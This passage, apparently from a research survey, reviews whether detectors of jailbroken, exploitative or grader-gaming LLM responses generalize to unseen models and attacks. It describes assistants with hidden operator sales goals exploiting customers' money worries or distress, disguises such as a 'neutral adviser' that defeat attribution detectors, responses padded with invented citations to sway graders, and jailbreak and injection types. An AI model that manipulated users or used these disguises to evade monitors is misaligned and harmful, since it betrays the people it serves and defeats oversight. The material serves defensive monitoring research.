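None of the detectors did worse on the unseen families. DeBERTa's accuracy held up, at just over 81% for both GPT and Gemini, so its threshold also carried over. Scores were slightly higher, probably because these replies were easier to classify. When Jiang and colleagues instead left one family out of training, ROC-AUC was 0.014 lower than for a control trained on a similar amount of data.

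The fine-tuned encoders still outperformed word counts by a large margin on every family. This suggests that context helps to identify exploitation, and that the advantage doesn't depend on having seen the generator's style in training. However, the detectors were trained on responses from nine models, which may be why they transferred so well. A detector trained on only one of those models could have done much worse.

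The results also suggest that better-behaved models are not necessarily harder to monitor. Across 14 models, Jiang and colleagues found no correlation between how strongly a model targeted vulnerable customers and how easily a detector that saw the customer's message and the reply recognised its exploitative pushes. When its operator gave it a sales goal, GPT-5.4-mini was less likely to exploit customers with money worries than customers who had said money was no problem. The detector still recognised its exploitative pushes with a ROC-AUC of 0.922.

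Most of the unseen models were smaller or faster versions rather than the strongest available. GPT-6.1-sol followed its operator's goal so rarely that it supplied only 20 replies for this task, too few for a separate result. The test also used only replies on which two language-model judges agreed, which removed many doubtful cases. No published study appears to have tested a response-only detector of jailbroken responses across the frontier models of 2026.

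## Whether detectors carry over to attacks they were not trained on

People keep inventing jailbreaks and sales tactics, but a detector's training data contains only the ones its developer had already collected. A held-out-attack test measures how well a detector recognizes attacks it was not trained on. Researchers remove every response produced by one type of attack from the training data, train the detector on the rest, and test it on the removed responses together with ordinary ones. They repeat this for each type of attack.

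### Why a random split is not enough

Suppose a dataset has 250 adversarial responses from each of four attacks. A random split that keeps 80% for training puts about 200 responses from every attack in the training set. The detector can then score well on the test set by learning a separate cue for each attack, so the score doesn't show whether it would detect a fifth attack.

A logistic regression detector can miss a new attack if it relies too heavily on a cue specific to one attack it was trained on. Suppose the detector has a bias of −1.5, a weight of 1.0 on a cue that all attacks share and a weight of 2.5 on a cue that only one jailbreak produces. A response with both cues has log-odds (z) of 2.0, or a 0.88 probability of being adversarial. A response to a new jailbreak has only the shared cue, so its z is −0.5 and its probability is 0.38. The detector misses it at a threshold of 0.5.

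Two studies measured how the split between training and test data affects detection, though neither used responses alone. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) trained a logistic regression on a language model's activations to recognise malicious prompts. Its ROC-AUC fell from 0.996 in five-fold cross-validation to 0.912 on datasets absent from training. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) looked for attacks in the requests that AI agents send to software tools. With features that described only the requests' metadata, ROC-AUC fell from 0.898 on a random split to 0.640 when the training and test sets shared no tasks, because the detector had partly learned which tools each task used.

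A test on held-out attacks must also hold out the requests, because otherwise a detector can recognise the subject of an answer even if the jailbreak was not in its training data. The test also needs a control detector trained on the same number of responses with the tested attack included, because removing an attack leaves less training data. Even a well-designed test uses a fixed set of attacks, whereas a real attacker who can query the detector may keep changing the attack until the detector misses it.

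### What attacks can share in the response

Jailbreaks with very different prompts can produce the same answer. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon might use a role-play or a Base64 message, and either way the instructions would list the same materials and steps. A detector of harmful content could therefore carry over to new jailbreaks more easily than a detector of jailbreak prompts.

The style of the answer may carry over too. The tutorial phrases that Luo and Gowda found in their detector's weights could appear in answers to any jailbreak that asks for instructions. But such phrases were uncommon in the successful outputs, and Luo and Gowda did not test the detector on an attack left out of its training data. Some jailbreaks also change the form of the answer, for example by asking for a story or a coded message, which removes the words that other harmful answers share.

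Responses to different prompt injections may have no features in common. One hidden instruction might make a model recommend a job candidate, and another might make it change a delivery address. The two responses differ in subject and style, and each is an ordinary sentence in its setting. Training a response-only detector on the first therefore doesn't help it detect the second.

Manipulative sales advice is in between. Jiang and colleagues had a language model sort, by tactic, 50,000 sentences in which an assistant used a customer's situation to pressure them. With distressed customers, about 70% of these sentences promised emotional relief. With customers short of money, 72% to 77% presented the cost as a saving or an investment. With customers who had nobody to ask, the assistant most often offered itself as someone to rely on. All of these sentences refer to the customer's situation,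 but their wording and arguments differ.

### How the hidden-goal study made its data

Jiang and colleagues wrote 540 everyday decisions in 12 subject areas, such as health, travel and insurance, each with two options. They first asked each of 15 language models for advice on each decision 20 times, without giving the model a sales goal. They kept a decision for a model only if at least 12 answers clearly chose an option and at least 80% of those chose the same one. The option the model did not favour then became the operator's goal, so they could attribute any rise in recommendations of it to the operator's instruction.

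Each customer message disclosed one of four situations: distress, lack of money, lack of knowledge or having nobody to ask. A matched control message stated the opposite, such as "Money is not an issue for me right now." The operator's system prompt came in five versions. The first contained no goal, and the second stated the goal openly. The third, the covert version, told the assistant to hide the goal and write like a neutral adviser. The fourth described the goal as company policy, and the fifth offered points for success.

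Of the 8,100 combinations of model and decision, 7,745 passed the filter. With four situations, two versions of each message, five system prompts and two replies each time, this gave 619,600 replies.

Two language models labelled every reply for whether it pushed the customer toward the goal and whether it exploited the disclosed situation. Their agreement, on a scale like Cohen's kappa, was 0.85 for pushing and 0.60 for exploitation. Two people also labelled 300 replies, and where they agreed with each other, the models' shared label matched theirs 96% of the time.

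The detectors had two main tasks. The exploitation task was to decide whether a push used the customer's situation. The attribution task was to decide whether a push came from an assistant with an operator's goal or from one that favoured the option without being told to. For both tasks, the training data contained only replies to openly stated goals, written by nine open-weight models, so the detectors had not been trained on the covert, policy and points versions of the attack.

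### Reading the message, the reply or both

The table shows the average ROC-AUC on the exploitation task over five model families and all four versions of the goal:

| Detector | Message only | Reply only | Message and reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF with logistic regression | 0.500 | 0.696 | 0.678 |
| RoBERTa | not tested | 0.862 | 0.887 |
| DeBERTa | not tested | 0.867 | 0.906 |

The customer's message alone was useless because of the balanced design. Adding it to the reply still helped the encoders, which can relate a sentence in the reply to what the customer said. It only added noise for the word-count detector, which has no way to relate the two.

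The message mattered more when exploitative replies were rare. A separate test used all the replies to open goals or no goal, 9.1% of which were exploitative pushes. From the reply alone, RoBERTa had a PR-AUC of 0.583, with 55% precision and 58% recall. Adding the message raised its PR-AUC to 0.692.

Jiang and colleagues also built counterfactual pairs to test whether the encoders used the customer's message. They took each pushing reply, replaced the customer's disclosure with its opposite, and had both judges label the new pair. For example, "Since money is tight, take the voucher" exploits a customer who is short of money, but makes little sense to one who has just said money is no problem. In 4,226 of the 4,810 message-reply pairs, the label depended on the message.

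A reply-only detector gets exactly half of these pairs right, because each reply appears once with each label. DeBERTa reached 96.1% with both texts and 59.1% with the message alone. This confirms that an encoder can learn to connect the two texts, but these pairs require it to do so more often than natural ones would. The judges considered only 14.3% of the swapped pairs natural, and adding the message raised DeBERTa's accuracy on the original replies by only 3.7 percentage points.

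### New phrasings, subjects and vulnerabilities

Several further tests changed one aspect of the exploitation task at a time. The detectors read both the message and the reply, so these results apply only indirectly to response-only detection. The table gives the average ROC-AUC of RoBERTa and DeBERTa:

| Change | Comparison score | Score after the change |
|---|---|---|
| One subject area left out of training | 0.886 | 0.884 |
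| Assistant told not to repeat personal details | 0.884 | 0.891 |
| Reply paraphrased | 0.867 | 0.854 |
| Reply paraphrased without its most telling phrases | 0.867 | 0.835 |
| Customer's disclosure in an unseen phrasing | 0.884 | 0.822 |
| One of the four situations left out of training | 0.840 | 0.730 |

The detectors did not depend heavily on the subject or on stock phrases. The score fell by only about 0.03 when the paraphrasing model could not use expressions such as "since you" and "given your". Rewording the customer's disclosure, for example as "I'm living paycheck to paycheck at the moment", lowered it twice as much.

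Leaving out a situation caused the largest fall. It is also the closest of these changes to a held-out attack, because the assistants used different tactics in different situations. The control had the same amount of training data, so the loss of 0.11 came from the missing situation. Leaving out a whole family of generators caused a much smaller fall.

On replies from the open-weight models, DeBERTa also missed more of the exploitative pushes aimed at customers in a vulnerable situation (15% to 29%) than of those in replies to the control messages (8% to 16%). Jiang and colleagues suggest that this is because an honest assistant also mentions a customer's distress or money worries to sympathise, so sympathetic and exploitative replies share many words.

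### When the operator hides the goal

The two tasks gave opposite results when the operator told the assistant to hide its goal. In this table, the exploitation detectors read the message and the reply, while the attribution detectors read only the reply. Besides the neutral adviser, Jiang and colleagues tried two other disguises on the open-weight models: a caring friend and a source of plain facts. All scores are ROC-AUC:

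| Operator's instruction | Generators | Exploitation | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open goal (as in training) | open-weight | 0.886 | 0.949 |
| Company policy | open-weight | 0.881 | 0.959 |
| Points for success | open-weight | 0.890 | 0.984 |
| Hidden, neutral adviser | open-weight | 0.894 | 0.612 |
| Hidden, caring friend | open-weight | 0.865 | 0.883 |
| Hidden, plain facts | open-weight | 0.906 | 0.480 |
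| Open goal | GPT and Gemini | 0.917 | 0.937 |
| Company policy | GPT and Gemini | 0.920 | 0.935 |
| Points for success | GPT and Gemini | 0.913 | 0.948 |
| Hidden, neutral adviser | GPT and Gemini | 0.901 | 0.533 |

Exploitation stayed detectable because an assistant has to bring up the customer's situation to exploit it, whatever tone it adopts. There are no separate reply-only results for each instruction, but DeBERTa's reply-only score over all four main versions of the goal was 0.856 on open-weight models and 0.885 on GPT and Gemini, so reply-only detection must also have carried over fairly well.

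Attribution has no such lasting cue. Assistants with an open goal probably sound more insistent than those without one, and a neutral tone removes that difference. People also found the task hard. Two annotators judged 50 pushes from neutral advisers and from assistants without a goal, and they were right 56% and 66% of the time. The reply-only detector was right on 58% of the same pushes.

More varied training data helped. When Jiang and colleagues trained the detectors on a mixture of all four main versions, without increasing the number of replies, attribution for the neutral advisers among the GPT and Gemini models rose from 0.533 to 0.843. But that mixture included neutral advisers. To find out whether one disguise prepares a detector for another, they trained reply-only attribution detectors on one style at a time, then on every style except the one in the test:

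| Trained on | Tested on open goal | Tested on neutral adviser | Tested on caring friend | Tested on plain facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open goal | 0.938 | 0.592 | 0.883 | 0.480 |
| Neutral adviser | 0.579 | 0.953 | 0.942 | 0.928 |
| Caring friend | 0.729 | 0.805 | 0.995 | 0.593 |
| Plain facts | 0.459 | 0.798 | 0.532 | 0.996 |
| The three other styles | 0.639 | 0.817 | 0.947 | 0.798 |

A detector trained on neutral advisers also detected the other two disguises, but not an open goal. A detector trained on plain facts scored almost perfectly on plain facts but below chance on an open goal.

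These detectors may have learned to recognise the style used to hide the sales goal rather than the goal itself. Only the assistants with a goal were told to write like a neutral adviser or to give only plain facts, so any trace of those instructions in a reply showed that the assistant had a goal. The detectors could therefore flag replies from an honest business that asks its assistant to be factual. Giving the same style instructions to assistants without a goal would remove this shortcut.

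### Responses altered to sway a grader

A detector that learns nothing from attacks can't become too dependent on the ones in its training data. A perplexity filter is of this kind, since it flags text that a language model finds improbable. For a passage of n tokens, perplexity is:

PPL = exp[ −(1/n) Σ ln P(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁) ]

A response has a perplexity of 4 if the model gives every token a probability of 0.25, and 1,000 if it gives every token a probability of 0.001. If ten tokens in a 400-token response have a probability of 0.001 and the rest have 0.25, the perplexity rises only from 4 to about 4.6. A sliding-window filter avoids this dilution by computing the perplexity of every run of, say, ten consecutive tokens and flagging the response if any run's perplexity exceeds the threshold.

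In *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning*, Alazraki, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested such a filter on responses altered to get a higher score from a language-model grader. They set the threshold so that the filter flagged at most 5% of unaltered responses. They also asked 16 annotators, who knew which alterations were possible, to classify a sample of 400 responses.

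| Response | Flagged by the filter | Flagged by the annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase found by automated search | 96% | 97% |
| Claim that the answer has been refined | 34% | 95% |
| Invented citation | 12% | 96% |
| Claim that most people approve | 7% | 100% |
| Verbose padding | 9% | 49% |
| Answer steered by a tuned system prompt | 10% | 14% |
| Unaltered | at most 5% | 12% |

The filter caught nearly all the responses with the automatically found phrase, which is an unusual sequence of words. It flagged false claims that most people approve of the answer hardly more often than unaltered text, because such claims are ordinary sentences. The annotators recognised all of these claims, because a sentence about an answer's popularity is out of place in the answer itself.

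Neither method was much use when a system prompt had shaped the whole answer. The annotators flagged 14% of these answers and 12% of the unaltered ones, so they could barely distinguish the two. The formulaic additions leave a recognisable sentence in the response, but a steered answer may differ from an honest one only in its layout or emphasis. Alazraki and colleagues did not train a classifier on these responses, so it is unknown whether word counts or an encoder would detect such subtle differences.

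### Indirect evidence from prompts

Two studies tested detectors on types of jailbreak prompt left out of training and got seemingly opposite results. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* trained a BERT classifier to distinguish jailbreaks from ordinary prompts, leaving out one type of jailbreak at a time. ROC-AUC was at least 0.99 on all five types tested. The classifier caught every prompt that claimed special system access or told the model to act as a superior model. It missed 4% of the role-plays and 8% of the ethical appeals, which were the least similar to the rest.

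The held-out test was easier than a test on entirely new attacks, because three of the five attack types belong to one family and closely related attacks stayed in the training data. Another classifier had assigned most of the type labels with just over 80% accuracy, so the training data probably also included some mislabeled prompts of the held-out type. On a random split, TF-IDF with boosted trees reached 0.987 and the fine-tuned BERT 0.997, but the study ran the held-out test only on BERT, so its results can't be used to compare feature families on new attacks.

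In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts by applying 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests. They trained probes on the activations of five open-weight models to predict from the prompt whether an attack would succeed. On attacks seen in training, the probes were right at least 70% of the time, and more than 80% for three of the models. They then held out each of the ten most successful attacks in turn. Average accuracy on the held-out attacks was typically below 70%, and on some it was below the 50% expected from guessing, which means that a cue associated with success in the training data was associated with failure on the new attack. Only the probes for a Mistral model did consistently better.

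The two results are compatible because the studies used different labels. Jailbreak prompts may share many features that distinguish them from ordinary prompts, such as talk of rules and roles, even if they succeed for different reasons. A detector of successful attacks that uses only the response can check for the harmful answer itself, regardless of why the attack worked. Neither study tested whether this makes transfer to new attacks easier.

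### Word counts and encoders on unfamiliar advertisements

*Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles* provides the most direct comparison of lexical and contextual detectors on new kinds of manipulative response. The researchers trained seven detectors on existing data to identify whether a language model had inserted an advertisement into a search assistant's answer. To simulate an advertiser trying to avoid these detectors, they had language models rewrite 1,904 test advertisements in four new styles, which were either overt or covert and appealed to either reason or emotion. The products, the original answers and the 4,316 answers without advertisements stayed the same.

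Covert advertisements that appealed to reason were the hardest to find. The table gives recall on them and on the style the detectors were trained on. The false-alarm rates are calculated from the reported precision and recall.

| Detector | False alarms | Familiar style | New style, same generators | New style, new generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest on word presence | 5.3% | 91.4% | 46.1% | 43.0% |
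| SVM on averaged word vectors | 40.4% | 81.2% | 53.9% | 50.8% |
| MiniLM on sentence pairs | 1.0% | 93.8% | 70.9% | 62.7% |
| MPNet on sentence pairs | 0.3% | 92.6% | 65.1% | 59.2% |
| ModernBERT on sentence pairs | 1.6% | 97.7% | 85.5% | 80.8% |
| BERT on tokens | 0.6% | 98.3% | 94.3% | 90.5% |
| ModernBERT on tokens | 0.2% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 98.9% |

A random split would have tested the detectors only on the familiar style, where the random forest was two percentage points behind MiniLM. On the new style, it was 25 points behind and missed more than half the advertisements. The change of style caused most of the drop in the random forest's score, since the new generators lowered it by only another three points.

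Context alone doesn't explain the best results. Both ModernBERT detectors are contextual, but the one that classified sentence pairs lost 12 points on the new style, while the one that classified tokens lost almost nothing. The token detectors learned from labels that marked which words named the product, named the advertiser or belonged to the rest of the advertisement. The instructions for the covert style still required the product's name, so even a subtle advertisement contained a cue these detectors had learned to find. They might do much worse on advice that steers a reader without naming anything.

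Jiang and colleagues' data also favour encoders, but only when the reply contains evidence of the target. On the exploitation task, the encoders stayed well ahead of TF-IDF, although three of the four versions of the goal were not in the training data. On attribution, the gap was only 0.03, and the encoders fell to near chance when the assistant posed as a neutral adviser.

There is no comparable evidence for contrastive representations. MiniLM and MPNet, which started as contrastive sentence encoders, lost 23 and 27 points on the new advertising style. But their further training used an ordinary classification loss, so these results don't show whether a contrastive loss on advertisements would have helped.

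Qiu and Li did use such a loss, but on prompts and question-answer pairs. When they transferred detectors between four datasets, classifying by class centres was on average 1.6 points more accurate than using a linear layer on the same encoder. The average ROC-AUC was only 0.006 higher, so most of the accuracy gain probably came from where the thresholds happened to fall. Class centres raised fewer false alarms (33% against 47%) but missed more harmful items (26% against 17%).

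Fine-tuned contextual encoders have therefore done best on unfamiliar manipulative responses, though the evidence comes from advertisements and sales advice. No published study appears to have held out a type of jailbreak from training and compared the three feature families on the responses alone.
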